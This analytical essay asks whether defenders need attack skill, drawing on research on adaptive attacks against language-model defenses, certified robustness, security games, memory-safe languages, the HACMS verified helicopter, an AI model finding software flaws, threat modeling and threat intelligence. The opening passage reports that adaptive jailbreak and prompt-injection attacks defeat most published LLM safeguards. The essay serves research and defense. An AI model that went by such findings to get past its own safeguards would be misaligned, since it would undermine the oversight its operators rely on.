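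Adversarial training works because the search for attacks responds to changes in the classifier. Training against a fixed set of known attacks fails once attackers adapt, and developers of language models have repeated this mistake. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 defenses for such models. Some were meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers, and others to stop instructions planted in a document or email from taking control of the model. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

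One of the defenses relied on a check meant to be secret from attackers. An automated attack beat the defense 76% of the time without using knowledge of the check and 95% of the time with it, so secrecy helped a little. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human testers collectively succeeded in all of them.

These results support a limited version of premise 1, that anyone who judges a defense by testing it needs a great deal of attack skill. The developers' figures were values of L(x, y) for the attacks they had tried, and v(x) was far higher. It is less clear whether developers need this skill themselves, because outsiders found these failures. Nasr and colleagues accept that no amount of testing can prove a defense robust, but they recommend that developers test their own defenses, since they are often in the best position to find the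 weaknesses, and make outside testing easy.

Work on certified robustness tries to prove a limit on the damage an attack can do. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, point out that adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst loss. If the search for attacks does badly on some version of the classifier, that version looks safer than it is, and training may favor it. They minimize an upper bound instead, so a version that is hard to analyze looks worse than it is, and training tends to avoid it. Their small network for recognizing handwritten digits got 4.2% of unaltered images wrong. They proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise its error rate above 35%, so the true worst case is somewhere between those two figures.

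A more recent method limits how sharply a classifier can react to changes in its input. Suppose a network gives each picture a score, positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". Its designers build it so that changing a picture by some amount never changes the score by more than K times that amount. If a picture scores 0.6 and K is 2, they can calculate, without finding an attack, that no change smaller than 0.3 will alter the label.

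With many layers, the easiest way to get K is to multiply the limits of the separate layers, but the result can be far too high. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this in *LipNeXt* by building the whole network so that K is 1. On CIFAR-10, their best classifier gets 92.7% of unaltered pictures right, and for 81.7% of pictures they can prove that it stays right under any change up to a certain size. Spread evenly over a picture, the largest such change would move each color value by less than one of its 255 steps. For changes three times as large, the proven figure falls to 55.8%.

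The 81.7% is not comparable with the 75.28% for adversarial training, because they use different measures of the size of a change. But accuracy on unaltered pictures can be compared, and it can fall further when robustness is proven than with adversarial training. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 91% of unaltered pictures right, and the ten most robust adversarially trained ones average about 78%. The *LipNeXt* classifier with the highest proven figure, 41.2% for the same very small changes, gets 57% right.

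Another technique averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of a picture and gives guarantees that hold with high probability. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) reports that it works with networks of any size. A valid proof can still be too weak to use. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) found that a certificate of the kind used for the digits is usually too conservative for networks with several hidden layers.

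Tests and proofs are useful together. *LiST* (2026) states that the true accuracy under the worst allowed attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under the attacks tried so far. If the two are close, the defender knows v(x) almost exactly. Neither figure applies to changes outside the allowed set, such as rotating the picture or covering part of it. Deciding which changes to allow requires some idea of what attackers might do.

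The two methods also differ in which system has the skill to attack. Adversarial training needs a program that makes attacks, but the classifier is separate from it and learns only to label pictures, not to attack other classifiers. A general-purpose AI agent that searched for ways to attack a hospital's network and also repaired it would combine both skills in one system.

### When the attacker's aims are unknown

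Real attackers do not always want to hurt the defender as much as possible, and the defender may not know what they want. Researchers study this problem with security games, in which the defender commits to a random schedule and the attacker watches it before choosing a target. According to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), Los Angeles International Airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used programs built on these games.

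Suppose an airport has two terminals and one patrol, which stops any attack on the terminal where it is. A successful attack causes a loss of 3 at the large terminal and 1 at the small one. If the patrol is at the large terminal three days out of four, chosen at random, and at the small one otherwise, the expected loss is 0.75 whichever terminal the attacker picks, and no other schedule has a lower worst case. The airport can guarantee this without a model of the attacker, but having one would improve the defense. If the airport knew, for example, that he cared only about the small terminal, it could keep the patrol there and lose nothing.

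*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) describes two options for a defender with partial knowledge of the attacker. In a Bayesian game, the defender assigns probabilities to several types of attacker. In a robust game, she assumes only that each of the attacker's payoffs lies within limits, and prepares for the worst case within them. Brown and colleagues treat uncertainty about the attackers' resources similarly, by solving their models for a range of resource levels.

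*Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) covers cases where several defenders protect different targets. Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus warn that under earlier solutions, a slight mistake about what the attacker wants can dramatically change how well each defender does. They construct solutions that withstand small mistakes.

The defender may also gain by hiding part of the plan. In a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues estimated that an infiltrator had a 4% chance of being detected with no improvements and an 11% chance with the largest set of visible ones. One hidden field of sensors and two surprise roadblocks raised the chance to 60%, although the researchers expected infiltrators to learn about them eventually. An AI that chose the hiding places would know about them from the start.

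## Defenses that do not depend on knowing the attacks

An attack-independent defense blocks a whole class of attacks even if its operator knows none of them, and several such defenses are in wide use. Any that protects a system well is a counterexample to premise 1, because its operator can do a good job without most of an attacker's understanding.

### How they work

In C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems and browsers, a program that has set aside memory for 100 characters can write 300, and the extra ones overwrite whatever is stored next to them. Someone who controls those extra characters can sometimes take over the program. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents this. Its compiler, which turns the programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that might use memory it has already released. The finished program also checks that each position is within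 the memory set aside before it reads or writes there, and stops if it isn't. These checks don't depend on how an attack works, so they also block overflows that nobody has thought of yet. Programmers get the same protection whether they have written exploits or never heard of overflows.

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that their work requires. If a hospital's appointment clerk can open the schedule but not medical records, someone who takes over her account gets only the schedule, whether he guessed her password, bribed her or found her screen unlocked. To set this up, an administrator needs to know who does what in the system, but doesn't need attack skill or knowledge of unfixed flaws.

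Phishing means tricking people into entering their passwords on a fake site. Passkeys and security keys prevent it by replacing the password with a secret number on the user's device. At login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device computes an answer that requires the secret. The device keeps a separate secret for each web address, and the browser provides the address of the current site. If a nurse follows a fraudulent email to a perfect copy of the hospital's login page, the copy has a different address. Her device has no secret to use there, so the page gets nothing even if she believes it is real.

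Formally verified software comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. Unlike a test, the proof covers every possible input. If the specification requires a drone to ignore any command without valid credentials, the proof covers all forged commands without anyone having to list them.

Cryptographers similarly prove limits on what attackers can learn. Claude Shannon proved the simplest case in the 1940s. Suppose a hospital sends a test result as 1 for positive or 0 for negative. The sender and receiver share a secret key, a 0 or 1 chosen by a coin flip. If the key is 0, the sender transmits the result unchanged, and if the key is 1, she transmits the opposite. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 may be looking at a positive result with key 0 or a negative result with key 1. Both keys are equally likely, so he learns nothing about the result, no matter how clever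 he is or how fast his computer is.

The proof does assume that the eavesdropper can read the message but has not seen the key, and that the hospital uses each key only once. If it used one key for two patients, an eavesdropper who saw the same digit twice would know that both patients had the same result.

Everyday encryption uses short keys many times, so its proofs are weaker. In a typical one, the attacker may request encryptions of any messages he likes. He then submits two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, picked at random, and has to guess which it was. The cryptographer proves that

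|P(A guesses correctly) − 1/2| ≤ ε for every attacker A who computes for at most time t,

where ε is a tiny number, provided that some mathematical problem is as hard as experts believe. The usual method is to show that anyone who guessed better than this could also solve the problem.

This is an upper bound on what any attacker within the limits can achieve. It uses only the part of an adversary model that covers the attacker's capabilities, which are what he can see, what he may request and how long he can compute. It leaves out who he is, what he wants and how he will proceed. As with the image classifiers, choosing the limits still takes judgment about attackers.

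### A red team against a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried formal verification against skilled attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that a professional red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles, with all the documentation and source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every one. The team took control of a small quadcopter in flight. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) adds that within an hour the team broke into the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

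Engineers then rebuilt much of the software on both aircraft. They rewrote important parts in a memory-safe language made for the project. They also installed seL4 on the computer that communicates with the ground. seL4 is a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) that has been proven to keep programs isolated from each other. They also proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials.

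After the program's second phase, the red team had another six weeks, again with full knowledge of the design and code, and could not break into either aircraft remotely. The engineers had also given the team complete control of one compartment, which ran ordinary Linux and camera software, but the team could not get out of it or disturb the flight. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter in flight and destroyed the camera software, but the flight controls kept working. In later flights, the helicopter withstood attacks from an infected maintenance device plugged into its USB socket and from camera software sabotaged before delivery.

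HACMS is therefore evidence against premise 1 even when the premise is limited to attackers who adapt, because the red team could study the finished defense before choosing how to attack it. But an intelligence service might spend far longer than the red team's six weeks, and the rules excluded attacks on the hardware. Both accounts also come from people who ran the program or worked in it. An attacker could still jam the radio. Someone who stole an authorized operator's identity could also order the helicopter to crash, because the engineers designed it to obey any command from a legitimate user.

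### Memory-safety flaws in Android

Google's figures for Android cover much more code than HACMS did, although they count flaws instead of testing the system against a red team. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from more than 70% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, while Google wrote more and more of its new code in Rust. A falling share could in principle mean only that other kinds of flaw had become more common, so the number of flaws per line of code is more informative.

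Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's approximately five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Google's historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++.

An estimate from a single flaw is very uncertain. If such flaws turn up at random, finding one is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of up to about 1.1 per million lines, which would still be some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. The comparison also favors Rust because people have had many more years to find the flaws in the older code, but that is unlikely to explain most of so large a gap.

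Safer code did not slow Google down either. Reviewers spent about 25% less time on changes in Rust than on changes in C++, and developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. But 80% or more of Android's vulnerabilities are not memory errors, and Rust's memory checks do not stop a login page from letting in the wrong person.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figure

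Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations that have five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on what each user can open, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. Staff can follow all five without knowing how to attack anything. But the last two rely on outsiders who study particular attacks and flaws, so these two controls count more against premise 2 than against premise 1.

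According to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024*, organizations that have the five controls are 92% less likely than others to claim on their cyber insurance. The review attributes the figure to "research from insurers" and does not describe the method. *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government speech for the scheme's anniversary, presents the figure as proof that the scheme works.

The evidence is weaker than that, because organizations choose whether to seek a certificate, and the ones that do are probably more careful in other ways. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organizations that held a certificate or once had, and 516 that never had. About 26% of the first group also followed ISO 27001, a more demanding security standard, compared with 11% of the second. The first group was also more worried about attacks, rating its concern at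 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the second.

Being 92% less likely to claim means claiming 8% as often. How much of that reduction is due to the controls depends on how often the kind of firm that seeks a certificate would claim without them. If such firms would claim a quarter as often as other firms, the controls cut their claims by about two-thirds, from 25% of the others' rate to 8%. If they would claim a tenth as often, the controls cut their claims by only a fifth. For selection to explain the whole figure, these firms would have to claim about one-twelfth as often as others without the controls. That seems too large a difference to attribute to carefulness alone, but neither document has the data to determine the actual rate. An earlier figure, of 80% fewer claims in 2022, compared organizations with the same insurance policy, which removes differences between policies but not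 between the organizations that hold them.

When Pye Tait Consulting asked certificate holders how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. These ratings are probably too high, since about 40% of the smaller organizations told the NCSC they were introducing the controls for the first time. If the ratings are right, the certificate itself changed little, but premise 1 is about whether the controls work. Firms can have the controls without the certificate, and a fifth of businesses in a 2023 government survey reported following all five. If some firms in the comparison group had the controls, the controls would look less effective than they are.

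Selection bias is less of a concern when somebody else decides that a business should be certified. St. James's Place, a wealth management company, asked the more than 2,800 independent businesses in its network to obtain the higher level of certificate, which includes a technical audit. The NCSC reports an 80% fall in security incidents, but does not describe how the company counted them or what else changed.

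Technical tests avoid this problem. In 2015, Jose Such and colleagues examined 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could use from the internet, and judged that the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of them. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. However, these studies counted vulnerabilities, and a single one can be enough for a serious break-in. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* also limits the scheme's threat model to attacks from the internet with publicly known tools. The results therefore support the claim that ordinary organizations can get good protection without attack skill, but they provide little evidence about opponents who study one target and adapt.

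### When the assumptions fail

Proofs and languages protect a system only as long as their assumptions hold. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that this Anthropic model found in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Cloud companies use such monitors to let customers who do not trust each other share one computer. Each customer's software runs as a "guest", which should have access only to its own memory. But the monitor has to communicate with the hardware, which works with raw memory addresses, so parts of its code cannot use some of the language's protections. The flaw was in one of these parts, and it let a hostile guest write to the host computer's memory.

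An attacker could easily have used the flaw to crash the host. Mythos Preview, which wrote working exploits for many other flaws, failed to write one that did more. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a bulletin Amazon's cloud business published the same day, describes a similar flaw that Anthropic reported in its Firecracker monitor. That flaw exposed only users who had turned on an optional component. Carlini and colleagues do not name the affected product, so the two flaws may or may not be the same.

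Such a flaw shows that programs in memory-safe languages are not always memory safe, but these languages can still greatly reduce risk. It also suggests that reviewers who understand attacks are still useful, and they can concentrate on blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler would otherwise forbid. In Android, these blocks contain about 4% of the Rust code.

A cryptographic proof can fail to protect a system because a proof about an algorithm does not cover mistakes in the code that implements it. Mythos Preview found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, including weaknesses that would let an attacker forge certificates or read encrypted messages. All the weaknesses it found came from mistakes programmers had made in implementing the algorithms.

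Formally verifying the code itself reduces this problem but does not remove it. Formal methods prove that a program meets its specification if certain assumptions are true. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* overstates this by describing them as proving the absence of bugs. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. In 2011, John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various C compilers, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. He found no errors in the middle part of CompCert after about six years of computer time, although he found some in that part of every other compiler he tested.

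Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defenses that only make attacks tedious, because a model gets through tedious steps quickly, while hard barriers should remain useful. This favors many defenses that do not depend on knowing the attacks, but it can be difficult to tell which kind a defense is. For example, they count address randomization, which hides where a program's data is stored, as a hard barrier, yet they also describe the model getting around it using a second flaw.

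### Designers and operators

People also have to decide which classes of attack are worth blocking, and they have mostly learned this from past attacks. Cofer and colleagues drew their security requirements from public catalogs of attack patterns and software weaknesses. They also had the red team act as "friendly adversaries" during development, so that each version could fix the flaws the team had found in the previous one. The NCSC considered many additional controls for Cyber Essentials and judged each by whether it would make a real difference under the scheme's threat model.

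Designers can therefore miss a class of attack that nobody has noticed. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct, so its proofs could not rule out hardware flaws. In January 2018, a few months after Fisher and colleagues published their account, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read data belonging to another.

This objection applies much more to designers than to operators. Rust's creators had to know that memory errors were worth preventing, but a programmer who uses Rust today does not. Even the designers needed mostly general, public knowledge. The designers of passkeys, for example, did not have to study a particular hospital's network, so their work gave them attack skills but did not teach them that network's layout or its unfixed flaws.

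Some design work does uncover weak points. When the tool that Cofer and colleagues used to check their designs cannot prove a property, it produces a counterexample, a series of events in which the system violates that property. Some counterexamples would outline an attack. Similarly, an AI that rewrote an infusion pump's software in Rust would probably notice the memory flaws in the old version, which many hospitals would still be using. But the manufacturer needs to do the rewrite only once and can supervise it closely, and the AI that looks after each hospital's pumps day to day never has to see the old code.

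Operators still have to deal with requests for exceptions. At a hospital, a supplier may ask to log in without a passkey, or a doctor may want access to every record in a database. An operator who understands attacks can judge which requests are harmless. Without that understanding, the operator can either refuse them all, which hinders some of the hospital's work, or grant them and gradually lose the protection.

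### Old systems

Verified software is difficult for most hospitals to adopt because they already own equipment built in other ways. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever fully verify all software, and they advise against verifying existing code because it is easier to write a program and its proof together. The seL4 microkernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, but its proof has about 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. AI that can write proofs may greatly reduce this work, but it would not get the new software into a scanner whose maker has gone out of business.

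Finding the flaws in old systems does not quickly make those systems safe either. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings by its models to the maintainers of the affected software, who had fixed 629 of them, or about 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

Google's experience suggests that owners can benefit without replacing everything. The share of memory-safety flaws in Android fell while much of its C++ code remained, because the company concentrated on new code. HACMS offers another partial solution, which Fisher and colleagues compare to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. As a first step with the helicopter, Boeing kept the existing Linux system and ran it on top of seL4. A hospital could similarly put an old scanner behind a small verified device that lets through only properly formed images. Whoever set this up would need to know what the scanner has to send and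 receive, but not what its flaws are.

A hospital still needs someone to look for flaws in equipment that nobody can replace or isolate, and to watch it for intruders. This work takes much more of an attacker's understanding, so premise 1 is more plausible for defending old systems than new ones.

### Clean air, masks and the study of pathogens

Biodefense, the protection of people against natural outbreaks and biological attacks, also has defenses that do not depend on knowing the attack. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles of about the size that is hardest to catch, and its filtering does not depend on which pathogen a particle carries. Ventilation and air filters also work against many pathogens. In a room where the air mixes well, doubling the flow of clean air eventually cuts the concentration of infectious particles, and so the number that people inhale, roughly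 in half. A school caretaker can arrange this without knowing anything about diseases, and it would also help against airborne diseases that do not exist yet.

These measures have weaknesses similar to those of the computer defenses. They target diseases that spread through the air, so they do little against those spread by contaminated water or mosquitoes. Masks fail when they fit badly or when people take them off to eat. Many older buildings cannot be ventilated well without expensive work. Somebody also has to identify the right class of threat. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public that covid-19 was not airborne, and early advice in many countries emphasized washing hands more than clean air.

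Vaccines, tests and most drugs are different, because each works against one pathogen or a group of related ones. Governments that want them early have a reason to study threats in advance, but people have long disagreed about whether they should. Supporters argue that a government cannot sensibly decide what to stockpile or watch for unless it knows which pathogens are dangerous. Critics answer that the research may cause an accident, that its results may help someone who wants to do harm, and that other countries may mistake it for a weapons program. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work for protective purposes, so whether research is allowed can depend on intentions that outsiders cannot see.

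Both worries have come up in practice. In 2021, the US Agency for International Development began a $125 million program to search for unknown animal viruses that might infect people. Critics said that a list of viruses that could cause a pandemic would also help anyone who wanted to start one, and the agency ended the program in 2023. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a defender who had the knowledge and materials because of his job.

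General measures let governments put off some of the dangerous research. Clean air and masks can slow an outbreak while scientists study the pathogen that has actually appeared, when their findings would give an attacker much less new information. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public. But testing and manufacturing took most of the year, so waiting does some harm, which better masks and ventilation would reduce but not eliminate.

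The case for relying on defenses that do not depend on knowing the attacks may be stronger in biology than in computing. A hospital can patch a flaw in its software, but human bodies cannot be fixed as quickly, so knowledge of how to harm them can stay dangerous for decades.

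## Threat modeling and threat intelligence

Security teams often use a threat model to decide which general defenses a particular system needs and where to put them. Many also buy threat intelligence about the attackers they expect. Both practices bear on premise 1 because they show how much defenders can do when they know their own system well but know attacks only secondhand.

### Three places to start

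*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) distinguishes threat models that start from the assets, from the attackers and from the software. Suppose a clinic is building a website where patients book appointments. A team that starts from the assets lists what the clinic most needs to protect, such as patient records and the appointment schedule, and asks how each could be harmed. A team that starts from the attackers lists possible attackers, such as a ransomware gang or a patient's violent former husband, and considers what each wants and can do. A team that starts from the software draws a diagram of the site's parts and asks what could go wrong at each.

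Shostack ran Microsoft's threat modeling program and came to prefer starting with the software. His approach follows four questions, which also appear in the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement of principles he wrote with 14 other practitioners.

To answer the question "What are we working on?", the clinic's team draws a diagram. It shows a patient's browser sending requests to a booking program, which reads and changes a database of appointments. Receptionists use the same program from inside the clinic. The team adds a dotted line, called a trust boundary, wherever data passes between parts with different privileges. One line separates the browser from the booking program, because the patient controls the browser.

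"What can go wrong?" To answer this, Microsoft's engineers use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat whose initials spell the name.

| Kind of threat | Example on the booking site | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | A stranger looks up or cancels a patient's appointment | Ask for the patient's name and date of birth |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | A patient alters the request his browser sends and moves someone else's appointment | Have the booking program check whose appointment it is |
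| Repudiation (denying an action) | A patient denies canceling, and the clinic cannot tell whether she did | Keep a log that users cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | An intruder learns why each patient is coming | Do not store the reason for the visit |
| Denial of service (making a system unusable) | Someone reserves every appointment for a month | Limit the bookings each patient can hold |
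| Elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have) | A patient opens the receptionists' page | Require a staff account for that page |

The engineers go through the diagram one element at a time, because each type of element is usually vulnerable to only some of these threats. They consider, for instance, whether someone could delete entries from a log to hide their actions.

Shostack answers the question "What are we going to do about it?" with four responses, in order of preference: change the design, use a standard protection, invent a new protection (with caution), or accept the risk. Not storing the reason for the visit is a design change, and it means that a break-in at the site can't reveal that reason.

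To answer "Did we do a good enough job?", the team checks that the diagram matches the finished program, that it has considered the relevant threats for every element, and that each threat has a response. These checks catch skipped steps but not threats to anything missing from the diagram.

### "Think like an attacker"

When Shostack joined Microsoft, he told developers to think like an attacker. After a meeting in 2006, one developer told him, with a lot of swearing, that he had no idea how attackers thought, and that if Shostack wanted him to read a book about it, Shostack could write the features customers were paying for while he read it. In *Think Like An Attacker?*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack compares the advice to telling people to think like a professional chef. Most people don't know how a chef plans a menu or cooks a hundred dinners in an hour, and being told to think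 like one doesn't teach them. He found that people were reluctant to admit they couldn't follow the advice.

Starting a threat model from the assets also confused people. Shostack gives the example of GDI, a Windows graphics library. A security expert might be able to list its assets, but anyone else would get stuck. Some of Microsoft's earlier methods had up to 11 steps, and he estimated that most people using them had received at most two hours of training in the past few years. Engineers know their own software, so he had them start with that.

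Shostack also argues that even experts misjudge how people think. US intelligence agencies spend billions of dollars on analysis, yet President Obama said that tribal divisions in Libya were greater than his analysts had expected. Shostack doubts that a software developer could do better at understanding a secretive hacking group. This argument applies more to adversary models than to attack skill, since someone can find a flaw, such as a door that does not lock, without understanding a burglar's motives.

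John Kelsey, a former security consultant, argued for the value of attack skill in a comment under Shostack's post. He had often found major problems just by sitting with a system's designer and asking why he couldn't do one thing or another. The designers knew their systems well and usually had all the information they needed to find the attacks themselves, but they liked their systems and looked only for reasons attacks were impossible.

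STRIDE solves part of Kelsey's problem by making designers look for trouble at every element. But he often found the attack only with his second or third question, and a checklist tends to prompt only the first. For example, the table's response to spoofing is to ask for a date of birth. This stops most strangers, so a team might consider the threat dealt with. Someone who then asked who else knows a patient's date of birth would soon think of the former husband, who could use the site to find out when she will be at the clinic. A team that had started from the attackers would probably have thought of him earlier.

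Another reply to Shostack is that the checklists came from studying attacks. Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard of Microsoft analyzed known flaws from a public catalog and Microsoft's own records to work out which threats to look for at each element. An engineer who uses their list relies on Hernan and Howard's understanding, much as a technician who installs a patch relies on the people who wrote it, so this reply supports premise 1 but counts against premise 2. The list also reflects its origins at Microsoft. Shostack doesn't claim that it applies everywhere, and he suggests that organizations with other kinds of software might replace it.

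Shostack concedes that defenders have to pay attention to what real attackers do, and denies only that defenders need to "walk a mile in their shoes". Braiterman, Shostack and colleagues go further in the *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, asserting that everyone can do threat modeling and that it does not depend on a "unique mindset". They base this on their experience in the field. A study in New York offers a partial test.

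### New York City Cyber Command

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, in *The Battle for New York* (2018), introduced threat modeling at the organization that defends New York's city government, which has more than 300,000 employees. Twenty-five of the organization's 67 staff completed the study. They averaged nearly 15 years of experience in IT and security, but none had applied a threat modeling method before. They had mostly prioritized prominent services such as NYC.gov or followed compliance rules.

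The researchers taught a method called Center of Gravity, adapted from military strategy. Each participant states a goal, identifies the asset on which everything else depends, and works out what that asset needs to function and how each need could fail. The participant considers who or what could cause these failures, including accidents, only after completing those steps, and then writes a plan to prevent them. The training consisted of a one-hour class, with an exercise about defending the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, and a one-hour individual session on the participant's own job.

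In the individual sessions, participants spent an average of 37 minutes on the analysis. Together they proposed 147 measures. By their own account, a third of these were new and another 31% would improve existing defenses. Two of the organization's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they identified, although only 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. Neither experience nor education significantly affected the quality of the work. One administrative worker with no technical role came to understand the risks of leaving a wiki and a shared drive open to too many people.

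The organization then adopted some of the measures, and the researchers checked its logs after 120 days:

- Staff had installed monitoring software on 1,331 machines that nobody had been watching, and used it to detect and respond to 541 intrusion attempts.
- They had added a second login step to 80 accounts. It stopped attempts to hijack five privileged accounts, apparently by people who already had the passwords.
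- In a 24-hour trial, 17 outside researchers found three unknown flaws in a public web server, which the staff then fixed.

These results are encouraging, but the study had no control group, and its participants were volunteers who may have been unusually interested. The leaders who judged the plans were judging their own staff. The 541 attempts are better evidence for the monitoring software than for threat modeling, because the software would have detected them whatever the reason for installing it. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures were straightforward, but they consider this a finding in itself, since the organization had followed the official standards and still lacked these measures.

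The class taught no attack techniques, so the study suggests that experienced defenders can quickly find worthwhile improvements without first learning to attack. It cannot show whether they would have found more with that skill. The defenders might have, since outsiders with attack skills found the three web server flaws. A participant had recommended inviting outsiders because automated tools can miss complex flaws.

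### Teaching attack or defense

Mink (2009), in *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit*, tested more directly whether learning to attack makes people better defenders. He compared two three-day courses that about 40 students, most from RWTH Aachen University, took in March 2007. He grouped the students by prior knowledge, then randomly assigned them to an offensive or a defensive course. The courses covered the same topics with different exercises. In the session on malicious software, all students installed a program that hides an intruder's presence. The offensive group then studied such programs more closely, while the defensive group practiced detecting them.

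For the final test, each student took over a company's computer with 12 planted flaws and bad settings, and had to complete three configuration tasks. The offensive group averaged 6.11 points out of 15 and the defensive group 5.70, which is not a significant difference. Judging by Mink's confidence intervals, the true difference could plausibly be anything from about one point in favor of the defensive course to almost two points in favor of the offensive one. With so few students, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

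The offensive group improved more on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, by 8.6 points out of 41 compared with 5.6. But at least one question was about which program could carry out a certain attack, so the test may have favored that group. Despite its larger gain on the test, the offensive group was not clearly better at defending the computer.

Mink had trouble keeping the offensive and defensive courses apart because administrators check their own systems with the same scanners and password crackers that intruders use. He also could not devise a suitable offensive exercise on firewalls or a defensive one on web applications, so both groups did the same exercises on those topics. The experiment therefore compares students who practiced attacking more with students who practiced it less, and cannot show how well people defend without any such practice. Mink ran the courses again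 in 2008, but *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) still reports only "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach".

Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (2015), compared students' skill at attack and defense. Seventy-five students at New York University each wrote a program to control who could read or change a file, and then wrote programs to get past their classmates' controls. The researchers ran 325 attacks against the 61 defenses that worked. Students who wrote good defenses also tended to write good attacks, but the reverse did not reliably hold. One likely reason is that an attack needs to find only one mistake, while a defense has to handle every case correctly and still allow everything it should.

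The results are correlations, and general programming ability may explain much of them. All the students also wrote their defenses first, so the good defenders may have learned how to attack by doing that work. If so, an AI could also begin defensive work without much attack skill and learn it along the way.

### From addresses to habits

The simplest threat intelligence consists of indicators of compromise, which are traces an attacker left on other systems, such as network addresses, web domains and file signatures. A file signature is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a match identifies an exact copy. Security software can check for thousands of indicators automatically, but an attacker can make one useless by renting a new address or changing a file slightly.

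More detailed intelligence describes attackers' habits, which the industry calls tactics, techniques and procedures. Suppose a gang gets into hospitals by phoning the help desk and posing as a doctor who has lost her password. A defender who knows this habit can recognize the gang even if it uses a new address every day. Habits are harder to change than addresses, but they are also harder for software to check for. According to *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, most shared intelligence still consists of simple indicators, because complete descriptions of habits are hard to make machine-readable.

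That essay describes ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, as a first step toward a standard form. MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, runs it. The catalog is a table in which each column is a tactic, something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an intrusion, such as getting in or stealing data. Under each tactic are techniques, the ways attackers have achieved it. The entry for each technique gives procedures, examples of particular groups or programs using it, along with advice on detection and prevention. For example, one technique for getting in is to log in with a real user's account, and a procedure might be a particular gang buying stolen passwords to do this.

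A defender can mark the techniques in the ATT&CK table that her alarms would catch, which shows her some of the gaps in her coverage. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat modeling with ATT&CK* also uses the table's information about real attacks to help answer the threat-modeling question of what can go wrong. But ATT&CK relies mainly on public reports, so it tends to lack techniques that nobody has caught an attacker using.

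### How little the feeds overlap

Vendors sell threat intelligence as a continuous feed of indicators and reports, and the leading ones charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the feeds of two leading vendors. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was 2.8% for network addresses, 4.0% for domains and 2.5% for file signatures. The highest overlap in addresses for any one group was 21%. When both vendors listed an indicator, the second listed it on average more than a month after the first, although this figure comes from only 44 cases. Each of the four free public lists the researchers checked contained less than 1% of either vendor's indicators.

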